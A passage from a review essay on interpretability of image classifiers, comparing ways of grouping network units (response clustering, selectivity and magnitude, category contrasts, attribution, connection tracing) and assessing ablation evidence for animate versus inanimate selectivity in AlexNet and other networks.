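Suresh and Carter conclude from the lack of a layer pattern for inanimate images that techniques like TCAV cannot identify some kinds of selectivity. TCAV measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept, such as stripes, in one chosen layer, so it might miss a function spread over many layers. But the poster's text gives no TCAV results, and one experiment that finds no pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Suresh and Carter also conclude that clustering can isolate units whose function is spread across the network. The deficits are better evidence for this, provided that the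 clusters contained units from many layers.

More recently, Andrade and colleagues found the clearest separation in AlexNet's later layers. They extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 labels by removing connections the network did not need for that label. The circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the whole network. They kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, the first fully connected layer. Circuits for animate and inanimate labels grew further apart through the early convolutional layers, and many connections in the later fully connected layers served almost exclusively one or the other.

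This doesn't contradict the poster, since a unit in a middle layer may feed connections used only for animate labels. But it suggests that inanimate images have a layer pattern too. Suresh and Carter's procedure could easily miss a pattern in the fully connected layers because they supply only 1.2% of the units it clusters. Individual classes may not follow the poster's pattern, since Hayne and colleagues found the most damaging group for juncos in a fully connected layer and the one for bookcases in a middle convolutional layer.

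### MobileNetV2

Suresh clustered MobileNetV2's units by their activations on animate and inanimate images, then removed each cluster. Removing one cluster caused a deficit 54 points larger on inanimate images than on animate ones, and removing another caused a deficit 77 points larger on animate images.

The units in the inanimate group had similar activation profiles, but those in the animate group, which had the wider gap, did not. This is odd because the procedure is meant to find groups of similar units, and Suresh does not explain how it produced the animate group. The algorithm may have had to assign every unit to a cluster and so grouped poorly matched units together, or Suresh may have combined several clusters.

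Suresh concludes that the network is functionally selective for inanimate objects but not for animate ones. This follows only if a selective group must both contain units with similar profiles and cause a selective deficit when removed. Judged by the deficits alone, the animate group is at least as selective as the inanimate one.

The abstract does not give the number of test images, but it was most likely 39 per category. All four deficits match multiples of 1/39 after rounding, and no smaller denominator fits them all. Three of the deficits are given to two decimal places, and the chance that three unrelated figures with that precision would all fit the same denominator of 39 or less is under one in a million.

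This is an inference. Multiples of 39 also fit, although with 78 images all four counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. If Suresh reported relative deficits, 39 could instead be the number of images in each category that the intact network classified correctly.

If there were 39 images per category, the counts and their approximate standard errors are:

| Group removed | Test images | Correct answers lost | Deficit | Standard error |
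|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate group | Inanimate | 31 | 79.49% | 6.5 points |
| | Animate | 10 | 25.64% | 7.0 points |
| Animate group | Animate | 28 | 71.8% | 7.2 points |
| | Inanimate | −2 | −5.13% | 3.5 points |

The standard errors assume that every image whose result changed did so in the same direction. If the network gained some correct answers while losing others, the standard errors would be larger.

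The slight improvement on inanimate images means little, because if only two images changed, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance.

The large deficits are much more certain. The gaps of 54 and 77 points have standard errors of about 10 and 8 points, so the small number of images cannot explain either gap. The 23-point difference between the gaps is less certain, with a standard error of about 12 points if the two tests are treated as independent.

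The counts also put bounds on the intact network's sensitivity. It must have classified at least 31 inanimate images correctly, because it lost that many correct answers after the removal, and at most 37, because it gained two. Its sensitivity to inanimate images was therefore between 79% and 95%. For animate images it was at least 72%.

A sample this small also covers few kinds of object. Even if every animate image had a different label, the 39 images would cover fewer than a tenth of ImageNet's 398 animal labels. A group of units that matters mainly for recognizing dogs could seem to matter for animate objects in general if many of the 39 images showed dogs.

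### A comparison with random groups

Hod and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters are special by comparing each one with random groups from the same network. They turned each network into a graph, with one node per channel in a convolutional network and one per unit in a fully connected network. For convolutional networks, they left the fully connected layers out of the graph.

The researchers measured the link between two channels either by the size of the weights connecting them or by the squared rank correlation between their activations over a set of images. Rank correlation compares the order of the images when sorted by each channel's activation, so it does not require the activations to rise in proportion.

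They then applied spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It does this by approximately minimising the normalised cut:

n-cut = ½ Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links between group Xᵢ and all the other nodes. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total strength of all the links at each node in the group, summed over those nodes.

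Suppose four channels have a link of 0.81 between A and B, another of 0.81 between C and D, and links of 0.04 between all other pairs. Each channel's links add up to 0.89, so any group of two has a volume of 1.78. Separating A and B from C and D cuts four weak links totaling 0.16, so the n-cut is 0.16/1.78, or 0.09. Separating A and C from B and D cuts both strong links and gives an n-cut of 0.96.

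Because checking every possible division of a large network would take too long, the program calculates k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which give each node k coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates. Hod and colleagues formed their 16 or 32 clusters either from the whole network at once or one layer at a time, and split any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer.

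For each group, the researchers drew 19 random groups matched by size and layer, so differences in size or layer cannot explain the results, although they could in the Colorado experiments. The researchers removed each group by setting the weights into or out of it to zero, then measured the drop in overall accuracy and the range of the drops across classes.

#### Two ways to summarise the results

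The Fisher statistic measures whether unusually many clusters do more damage than their random groups. Each cluster gets a rank r among the 20 groups, where 1 is the most damaging, and a percentile of p = (r − 0.5)/20. For n clusters, the statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

If clusters are no different from random groups, F averages 0.98. A cluster that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that ranks last adds only 0.03. A few very damaging clusters can therefore raise F above 0.98 even if most of the others do little damage. For example, if three of ten clusters rank first and the other seven rank last, F is 1.12.

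The effect measure describes the typical cluster. If x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from its random groups, the measure is the average over all clusters of

2x / (x + μ)

The score ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the cluster does as much damage as its random groups. A cluster that does twice as much damage scores 1.33, and one that does half as much scores 0.67.

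The following table gives the range over the four ways of clustering each network:

| Network and images | Accuracy drop: F | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: F | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 0.53–0.64 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.41–0.70 |
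| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 0.79–0.88 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–1.13 | 0.96–0.98 |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ResNet18 is an 18-layer classifier. The figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 combine five trained copies of each network.

#### Important clusters, but few class-specific ones

In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, removing a cluster did unusually large damage to overall accuracy more often than chance would predict (F significantly above 0.98 after correction for the number of tests). But the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of units. In ResNet18, every average effect was slightly below 1, so a minority of clusters must have produced the high F values.

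The damage was rarely class-specific. The class-range F was significant in only two of the 20 combinations, and every average effect was below 1. In VGG-16, effects of 0.79 to 0.88 mean the range across classes was roughly 22% to 35% smaller for clusters than for random groups.

Both exceptions came from the CIFAR-10 network when Hod and colleagues clustered by weights. Clustering the whole network gave a class-range F of 2.12 but an average effect of only 0.41, and clustering each layer separately gave 1.27 and 0.69. Evidently, some clusters affected particular classes much more than random groups did, while many others had a smaller range than random groups. Whole-network clustering gave similar F values with 8 and 12 clusters (1.94 and 2.01). Clustering the same networks by activations produced no such exception, so these results are weak support for grouping units by similar responses.

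Although the clusters had low class specificity, their units seem to share visual features that are useful for many classes. Hod and colleagues also generated artificial images that activated all the members of a group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate an entire group, its members probably respond to related features. In VGG-16, clusters reached slightly higher activations than random groups, with effects of 1.04 to 1.08. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on activations scored 1.33 and 1.38, or roughly twice the activation of random groups.

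A small demonstration shows that the method can find groups of units with distinct functions when a task calls for them. Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits placed side by side and output the last digit of the sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups showed this pattern less clearly.

Clusters might also look important only because they contain duplicate channels. Hod and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because clustering by activations should find duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not consistently find groups that were more important. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout, which should contain fewer duplicates. The class-range effects for these networks are as high as 1.08, but the table for a different measure has nearly identical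 figures. One of the tables is probably a misprint, so these networks can't count as another exception.

Later summaries by the same researchers differ in emphasis. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers as often highly clusterable and locally specialised. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) adds that not all the groups were important and coherent, which is more consistent with the gap between the Fisher statistics and the average effects. Neither summary implies that a "specialised" group is devoted to one class.

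### Why this does not refute the Colorado results

Clustering by squared correlation can put units with opposite preferences in the same group. If one unit responds to animals and another to furniture, their correlation might be −0.9. Its square is 0.81, the same as for two animal units with a correlation of 0.9. Removing a group that contains both kinds of unit would harm both super-categories and hide the selective effects that Suresh and Carter were looking for. Clustering by weights has a similar problem because it ignores the sign of each weight.

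For convolutional channels, some of this information is lost before the correlation. Hod and colleagues summarised each channel by summing the absolute values of its pre-ReLU activations. A channel with strongly negative values everywhere therefore counts as highly active, although the ReLU would set them all to zero.

The class range also measures something different from the performance gap. In a hypothetical example, removing group P lowers performance by 40 points on every animal label and no other label, while removing group Q lowers it by 70 points on one breed of dog and leaves the other 999 labels unharmed. The class range is 40 points for P and 70 for Q, but the performance gap is 40 points for P and less than 0.2 for Q. P is the better choice in a search for an animate group, even though Q has the wider class range.

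Still, a strong animate group like P would have a much wider range than a group that harms every label equally. If such groups were common in VGG-16, the average effects would probably have been higher. The results make it less likely that most clusters serve one super-category, but they are weak evidence about whether a few do. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so 32 clusters could produce as many as 416 groups after the division by layer. One good animate group could easily have little effect on an average over that many, whereas Suresh and Carter's rule is designed to pick out the most selective cluster.

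The missing fully connected layers are another important difference, since Andrade and colleagues found the clearest separation between animate and inanimate circuits there. A fairer test would cluster by signed correlations, include those layers, and compare the performance gaps with those of matched random groups, as in the corrected protocol.

### Later experiments

More recent studies also give mixed evidence that groups in ordinary networks specialise. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on connections between four groups of units. They tested the networks with each group switched off, then with only that group left on. In one network trained this way, a single group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups in ordinary networks also specialised in particular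 labels, so the penalty did not make groups more specialised.

That seems to support the Colorado results more than the work of Hod and colleagues does, but Golechha and colleagues did not group units by similarity of response. In the networks trained with the penalty, the groups were arbitrary blocks of equal size. If Golechha and colleagues used the same blocks in the ordinary networks, those groups were much like random ones. Their specialisation would then show why a selective deficit must be compared with the effect of removing random groups.

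The groups also don't always follow the boundary between animate and inanimate things. One group that mainly helped classify ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds, which Golechha and colleagues suggest is because all three have a pointed front. Removing such a group would harm the classification of both animate and inanimate things.

Golechha and colleagues also measured how separate the clusters in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network are, using the share of squared weight on connections within clusters. With two clusters, the share was about 60%, compared with 50% for a random division. They describe such clusters as "highly enmeshed". A cluster like this can still be important, but removing it also disrupts many calculations in the other cluster.

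Class specialisation may depend on training a network to produce it. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) measures how much information the choice of module gives about an image's class, where zero means none. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the score was 0.114 for an ordinary network, 0.139 for one trained to concentrate its weights within fixed groups, and 0.493 for one trained with the paper's method for making modules specialise. Accuracy was similar for all three, at about 48% or 49%. The experiment did not test the effect of removing modules.

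In transformers, a newer type of network, the results vary by layer. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) compares clusters of neurons that are active together with neurons selected as important for a class. In an image classifier, the important neurons were more concentrated in particular clusters than random neurons were, and this pattern was stronger in the earlier layers than in the central ones. The poster, by contrast, emphasizes the middle layers, although a transformer's layers do not correspond closely to AlexNet's.

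A comparison with random controls gave a clear positive result in a language model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reports that removing all six neurons tied to the use of "an" substantially changed the model's predictions, while removing six random neurons changed most of them very little. Six neurons is a tiny group, so the number removed cannot explain the effect. Using "an" is also a much narrower behaviour than recognising animate things.

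Researchers can produce selective damage in image networks more easily by choosing units for their category preference than by looking for clusters. The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* reports silencing units selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words. Removing the face units impaired recognition of ImageNet categories that depend on facial features, such as dog breeds, while removing the scene units impaired recognition of places and large objects. A trained network can therefore contain groups of units whose removal has different effects, even if clustering by overall similarity fails to find them.

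## Whether units that respond alike also matter alike

Suresh and Carter group units by what activates them, then remove a group to find out what it contributes to the network's answers. This method makes sense only if units that respond to the same images also affect the answers in similar ways. The MobileNetV2 experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the units in the animate group, which produced the wider gap, had dissimilar activation profiles.

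### How responses and effects can differ

The effect of removing a unit depends on its activation and on the weights that carry the activation forward. For a unit i in the last hidden layer, which connects directly to the scores, zeroing its activation on image x changes the score of label c by

Δy_c(x) = −h_i(x) w_ci

where h_i(x) is the unit's activation and w_ci is its weight into that score. Clustering by response compares the activations and ignores the weights.

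Here are three invented units in a network with only two scores, animate and inanimate:

| Unit | Cat | Dog | Sofa | Chair | Weight into animate score | Weight into inanimate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 respond identically, but one raises the animate score and the other lowers the inanimate score. Unit 3 has the same weights as unit 1, but their responses are uncorrelated. Clustering by response therefore pairs unit 1 with unit 2, while clustering by weights pairs it with unit 3.

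Removing units 1 and 2 reduces the correct category's lead by 4 points for both the cat and the dog, and changes nothing for the furniture. Removing units 1 and 3 reduces the lead by 4 for the cat and 2 for the dog, but increases it by 2 for the sofa, because unit 3 was adding to the wrong category's score. Both removals harm the animals and not the furniture, but only removing the response cluster, units 1 and 2, leaves the furniture unchanged. Response clusters can be useful even when they differ from clusters based on effects.

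Response clusters are less useful when the effects of the units within a cluster cancel. Suppose a fourth unit responds exactly as unit 1 does but has a weight of −1 into the animate score. Response clustering would group the two units, and removing both would leave every score unchanged.

### Clustering the same units both ways

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how often the two kinds of clustering agree. They used "upstream" measures, which compare how two units depend on the image, and "downstream" measures, which compare how the output depends on the two units. Each measure is the absolute value of an average over K images:

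| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Their activations rise and fall together | \|Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)\| / (K − 1) |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Changing the same pixels affects both | \|Σₖ Σ_p (∂hᵢ/∂x_p)(∂hⱼ/∂x_p)\| / K |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Changing either affects the same scores | \|Σₖ Σ_c (∂y_c/∂hᵢ)(∂y_c/∂hⱼ)\| / K |
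| Loss Hessian | Downstream | The effect of one on the network's error depends on the other | \|Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ\| / K |

Here x_p is a pixel, y_c is a score and L is the error that training reduces. The researchers used each measure with and without dividing it by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), where Sᵢᵢ is unit i's similarity to itself, which made eight measures. The division turns covariance into the absolute value of the correlation. For the invented units, the correlation is 1 between units 1 and 2 and 0 between units 1 and 3. The divided output sensitivity is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

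For each measure, the researchers looked for the division of a layer's units that maximises the modularity score

Q = Σ_g (e_g − a_g²)

where e_g is the share of all the similarity in the layer that lies between members of cluster g. The second quantity, a_g, is the share that involves the cluster's members, with each link split equally between its two ends. In the earlier example of four channels with two strong links of 0.81 and four weak ones of 0.04, dividing them into the two natural pairs gives a Q of 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. Putting all four in one cluster gives 0, and keeping them all separate gives −0.25. Maximising Q therefore also settles the number of clusters.

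Lange and colleagues trained 270 fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained nine networks for each of 30 settings, which varied the dropout rate or the penalty on large weights. They kept the 249 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy and measured similarity on images held out from training.

The researchers had expected the eight measures to give broadly consistent clusters. Upstream measures usually agreed with one another, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Each comparison used the same layer of the same trained network, so the difference can only come from the measure. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 1 but show the averages only as colours on a chart, so it is hard to tell how low the agreement between the families was.

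Training did not cause the difference between upstream and downstream clusters, which was slightly larger in 500 networks with random weights than in the trained ones. Training mainly made the upstream measures agree with one another, and even these hardly agreed when training included little dropout or weight penalty. Clusters based on response alone can therefore change with the choice of response measure.

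The test is demanding for response clustering and differs from Suresh and Carter's procedure in important ways. Like the squared correlations of Hod and colleagues, the absolute values group units with opposite preferences, and they treat a unit that raises a score as similar to one that lowers it. The downstream measures describe the effect of a small change in activation, whereas ablation makes a large one. Lange and colleagues did not remove clusters, so they did not test whether removing the upstream clusters would cause selective deficits. They expect the mismatch to extend beyond these networks, but say it is unclear whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution.

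One of their results supports clustering by response. They had predicted that dropout would make the units harder to cluster, but it raised Q more than any other setting while barely changing the number of clusters. They conclude that dropout turned the units within each cluster into near-copies. Clustering by response would group these near-copies, so the experimenter would remove them together. In AlexNet, this benefit is most likely in the two dense layers that had dropout, but they account for very few of the units.

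### Maps of activity, selectivity and damage

In a 2020 study, Meyes and colleagues compared how units respond with the damage caused by ablating them. They trained a network with three convolutional and two dense layers separately on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For each trained network, they recorded every unit's activations on 9,984 test images and used UMAP to place the units on a two-dimensional map, where units that respond alike tend to be neighbours.

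They then coloured the map three times, by activity on one example image, by class selectivity, and by the ablation effect selectivity index, which measures how far the damage from removing a unit falls on one class. If units that respond alike also mattered alike, neighbours on the map would have similar values of this index. If the most active or most selective units for a class were also the ones whose removal harmed it most, the coloured areas would coincide.

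Grouping units by response and grouping them by the effect of their removal gave different results. In the clothing network, the units most selective for trousers formed different clusters from the units most active on a picture of trousers, and the pattern of damage from removing units matched neither. However, the maps showed the same classes having more units. More than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for a second type of clothing, and almost three times as many harmed trousers most selectively when removed as harmed the second type most selectively.

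This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Meyes and colleagues compared the maps by eye and reported no measure of overlap. The activity map shows responses to a single image, while the damage map uses all the test images of a class. In the convolutional layers, they removed whole filters and gave every unit in a filter the same damage score. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because units in the same filter could respond differently and be far apart on the map.

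Noise could also explain part of the mismatch. The networks lost little accuracy even when the researchers removed 10% of a layer, so removing one unit probably changed the network's answer for very few images. The ablation effect selectivity index doesn't measure the size of the damage, so a strong colour on the map could come from changed answers on only a handful of images. Meyes and colleagues also acknowledge that removing single units can't distinguish a unit that is important by itself from one that is part of an important path.

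Another test in the same study gives clearer evidence that activity is a poor guide to damage. The researchers took the network that lost 30.9 points on one Japanese character when they removed half its first-layer channels, and checked how well each later layer still separated the ten classes. For each image, they counted how many of its six nearest neighbours on a map of the layer's activity belonged to the same class. The separation hardly changed until the output layer, where the misclassified images no longer formed distinct groups.

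### Units that are both selective and active

Hayne and colleagues, including Suresh and Carter, replaced clustering with a simpler way of grouping units. They chose 50 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, then calculated every AlexNet unit's average activation on the class of interest and on a random sample of other classes. The difference is the unit's selectivity for the class, and its average activation over all images is its magnitude.

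They ranked the units in each layer by selectivity and divided the ranking into quarters. They then split each quarter into four equal groups by magnitude, which gave 16 groups per layer. They zeroed one group at a time and measured how many places the correct label fell in the network's ranking of labels.

Removing the group highest in both selectivity and magnitude generally did the most damage. It did far more than removing neighbouring groups, so damage did not increase gradually across the grid. Removing highly selective units with weak activations did little damage. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found such a weak relationship between selectivity and damage because ranking units by selectivity alone mixes the influential ones with many that hardly matter.

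Hayne and colleagues measure selectivity as the difference between a unit's average response to one class and its average response to the others, while Morcos and colleagues divide that difference by the sum of the two averages. For example, a hypothetical unit that averages 10 on bookcases and 8 on other classes has a difference of 2, and so does a unit that averages 3 and 1, but their ratios are 0.11 and 0.5. A group that Hayne and colleagues call selective can therefore include units that respond strongly to almost everything.

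The 16 groups are equal in size only within a layer. Each contains 18,150 units in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, 4,056 in the third and 256 in each dense layer. The most damaging group for bookcases is in the third convolutional layer and has about 16 times as many units as the most damaging group for juncos, which is in the second dense layer. This makes the fall of nearly 300 places for bookcases hard to compare with the limit of 60 for juncos. Hayne and colleagues list the unequal sizes as a limitation. Comparisons within a layer are fairer because the groups are the same size, although the other 15 are not random groups.

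The researchers also tested eight classes in VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, and found the same pattern. It was strong in VGG16, but in the other two networks removing several of the groups did substantial damage, and in MobileNetV2 strongly active groups were consistently important. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation may spread information about a class across more units, but that doesn't explain the difference between networks, since they say VGG16 uses it too.

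#### What this means for clustering

Two units can have the same selectivity for bookcases and the same magnitude but respond quite differently to teapots, dogs and trucks. The units whose removal most harms a class therefore need not have similar response profiles, and clustering by response could put them in different groups. Hayne and colleagues did not measure how similar the profiles in each group were, so their experiment does not rule this out.

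Standardising the profiles hides the difference between units that respond strongly and units that respond weakly, although the damage in AlexNet depended heavily on response strength. A researcher could address this by clustering the standardised profiles and then dividing each cluster by average activation. If removing the strongly active units caused almost all the damage, the other units would be in the cluster only because they responded to the same images.

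Magnitude may matter partly because zeroing changes very active units the most and has no effect on a unit already at zero. Replacing each unit's activation with its mean would be a useful comparison, because it also disturbs a unit whose inactivity is informative.

Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that identify a class from the activations of one group of units. The probes did well with groups selective for the class and with groups selective against it, yet removing the second kind had no effect on the network's recognition of the class. This could be because zeroing a unit that is already quiet changes very little, even though a probe can use the fact that the unit is quiet whenever, say, a junco appears. The result shows that information in a group's activations can have little influence on the network's answer, at least as measured by zeroing.

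### Choosing units by a category contrast

A researcher who has chosen a category can select units that respond more to it than to other categories. Researchers at the Kempner Institute did this in a version of AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. It was trained to produce similar outputs for distorted copies of the same photograph and to make the numbers in each output carry different information.

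The researchers borrowed their method for selecting units from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and other objects, and scrambled pictures. A unit counted as a face unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds of picture, in separate tests corrected for multiple comparisons. They treated each position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit, as Suresh and Carter appear to have done.

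In the trained network's first dense layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In a network with random weights, 14.6% were, so passing the statistical test for selectivity is not evidence that a unit learned anything about a category. On a second set of 400 pictures, the selectivity persisted in the trained network but not in the random one.

To test recognition, the Kempner Institute researchers trained a final layer to assign ImageNet's 1,000 labels and left the rest of the network unchanged. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, which happened 61.5% of the time on average. They then zeroed all the units selective for one category, throughout the network, and measured how much accuracy fell for each label without retraining.

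The experiment used half of the validation images to find the ten labels that each removal harmed most, and the other half to measure the harm. The images used to identify the selective units came from a different collection, so choosing the units, choosing the labels and taking the final measurement each relied on separate images.

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten labels most affected. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on those labels by 2.4 points. Across all 1,000 labels, the losses from removing face units and scene units had a correlation of −0.21. The average correlation between pairs of removals was 0.02, so the four groups evidently mattered for different labels.

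#### Response as a guide to damage

The experiment also gives the best evidence here that response can predict damage. For each group, the Kempner Institute researchers compared how strongly images with each of the 1,000 labels activated its units before the ablation with the change in that label's accuracy afterwards. The average correlation was −0.57, so labels that activated a group more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when it was removed. Activation accounted for about a third of the variation in the damage.

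When the researchers removed matched random groups as a control, the losses no longer varied meaningfully between labels, and the correlation fell almost to zero. The original result also held when they chose the face units differently. The correlation was −0.54 using only the most selective 1% in each layer and −0.60 using only the first dense layer.

Random groups are a less helpful control for judging whether zeroing units exaggerates the link between a group's activation and the harm from removing it. They respond fairly evenly to different labels, so their activation can predict little about which labels their removal will harm most. The researchers suspect that part of the link comes from the ReLU, which passes on only positive activations.

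These results are compatible with those of Lange and colleagues. A group can respond strongly to faces and matter for recognising labels whose images contain faces, even if its members influence the scores in different ways. Suresh and Carter may need only this looser agreement between response and effect.

A contrast between categories can group units that response clustering would separate. Two face units may respond differently to tools, plants and buildings, which lowers the correlation between their response profiles, but the contrast selects both if they respond more to faces than to each alternative. However, it finds only units for categories the researcher thinks to test, and it misses units that help the network recognize a category without responding more to it than to others.

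The groups also cross the boundary between animate and inanimate things. Removing the body units most harmed recognition of animals and clothing, while removing the word units affected recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. If AlexNet uses similar groups when trained with labels, a cluster whose removal harms recognition of only animate images may combine several narrower groups.

### Choosing units by the damage they do

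Another approach ignores responses and ranks filters by how much their removal harms each task. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, 2022) ranked filters this way to study faces and objects. They report that networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for them, although nothing in the design required it. Other visual categories also separated, but to varying degrees, so faces may be an unusually favourable case.

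In the same study, a network trained only on objects was poor at recognising faces, and one trained only on faces was poor at recognising objects. This suggests that the two tasks need different features, which could explain why a network trained on both separates them. Animals and furniture may share more features, since both have legs, edges and textured surfaces. The separation that Dobs and colleagues found therefore supports an animate group in AlexNet only indirectly.

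Ranking filters by how much their removal harms a category can group filters that respond to different things. One might detect eyes and another the outline of a head, and both would rank highly for faces. A researcher can then compare the rankings for two categories to see whether they depend on the same filters. In a layer with 100 filters, two lists of the 20 most important would share four on average by chance. An overlap of one or two would therefore suggest separation, and an overlap of 15 would suggest shared use.

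A ranking of units by the effect of removing each one alone can be mostly noise, as Mishra found for neurons in language models. The researcher also needs separate images for the ranking and the final measurement.

Redundancy is a further weakness, because two filters that can substitute for each other would both rank near the bottom. Clustering by response could find the pair, provided that they respond alike. A step-by-step search like that of Zhou and colleagues can also find some redundant filters, but it may miss two interchangeable ones because removing the first has little effect while the second remains.

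### Clustering by attribution

A researcher can also combine response and effect in a single number. The attribution of a unit on an image is an estimate of how much it contributes to some output, such as the animate score minus the inanimate score, m(x):

attribution_i(x) = h_i(x) × ∂m/∂h_i

A unit's attribution is its activation multiplied by how much m changes with a small change in that activation. The units can be clustered with the same algorithms as before, this time using a table of their attributions over all the images.

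In the example at the start of this section, units 1 and 2 each have attributions of 2, 2, 0 and 0 on the four images, and unit 3 has 2, 0, 2 and 0. Unit 4 responds like unit 1 but has the opposite effect, so its attributions are −2, −2, 0 and 0. Clustering by attribution would keep units 1 and 2 together and separate unit 4 from them. Clustering by response could not separate units 1 and 4, because they respond alike. A unit whose activation never affects the scores would have an attribution of zero on every image.

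The attribution estimate is exact for the last hidden layer but can be badly wrong in earlier ones. When max pooling passes on only the larger of two neighbouring activations, a small change in the smaller one has no effect. The unit with the smaller activation therefore has zero attribution, even if its activation would be passed on once the other unit was removed. Clustering by attribution could leave this unit in place, whereas clustering by response might well remove both, because neighbouring units with the same filter tend to respond alike.

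### Following connections instead of units

All these methods remove whole units, which is a problem if one unit helps the network recognize several categories. A unit that responds to fine texture might contribute to "poodle" through one connection and to "doormat" through another. Removing the unit would harm recognition of both categories, while cutting one of those connections would harm only one.

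The circuits that Andrade and colleagues extracted from AlexNet consist of connections, so they can separate two uses of the same unit. This may be why those circuits showed clear animate and inanimate routes, while clustering units by their responses has given mixed results.

However, the search has to be repeated for every label, and it looks for connections that are sufficient for recognition. The network may also use other circuits to recognize the same category, so extracting one sufficient circuit would not show that the intact network depends on it. A researcher would still need to remove that circuit and measure the deficit.

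### Comparing the methods on AlexNet

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need. The following counts are for AlexNet and leave out repetitions for cross-validation and random controls:

| How the groups are chosen | What it can find that response clustering misses | What it tends to miss | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response clustering with Ward, 2 to 20 clusters | | Units with different responses that serve the same category | 38 removals |
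| Selectivity and magnitude | Strongly active units that matter for one class but have different overall profiles | Units that help without preferring the class | 112 removals for each class |
| Category contrast | Units that share one preference and differ otherwise | Categories nobody thought to test | One removal for each category |
| Ranking by damage | Filters with unrelated responses that serve the same task | Filters with backups | 1,376 single removals for the convolutional channels |
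| Attribution clustering | Units with the same responses and opposite effects | Backups that are inactive or blocked until another unit is gone | One extra backward calculation for each image, then the removals |
| Connection tracing | Separate uses of the same unit | Alternative routes to the same answer | A separate search for each of 1,000 labels |

For Suresh and Carter's question, the category contrast is the most useful comparison because it needs only one removal. The researcher could count the units the winning animate cluster has in each layer, then select the same number from that layer with the strongest preference for animate images. If removing the selected units produces an equally wide gap on new images, clustering has not improved on a much simpler method. If the cluster produces a wider gap, the next step is to examine its members that have no preference for animate images,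 since a contrast would have left them out.
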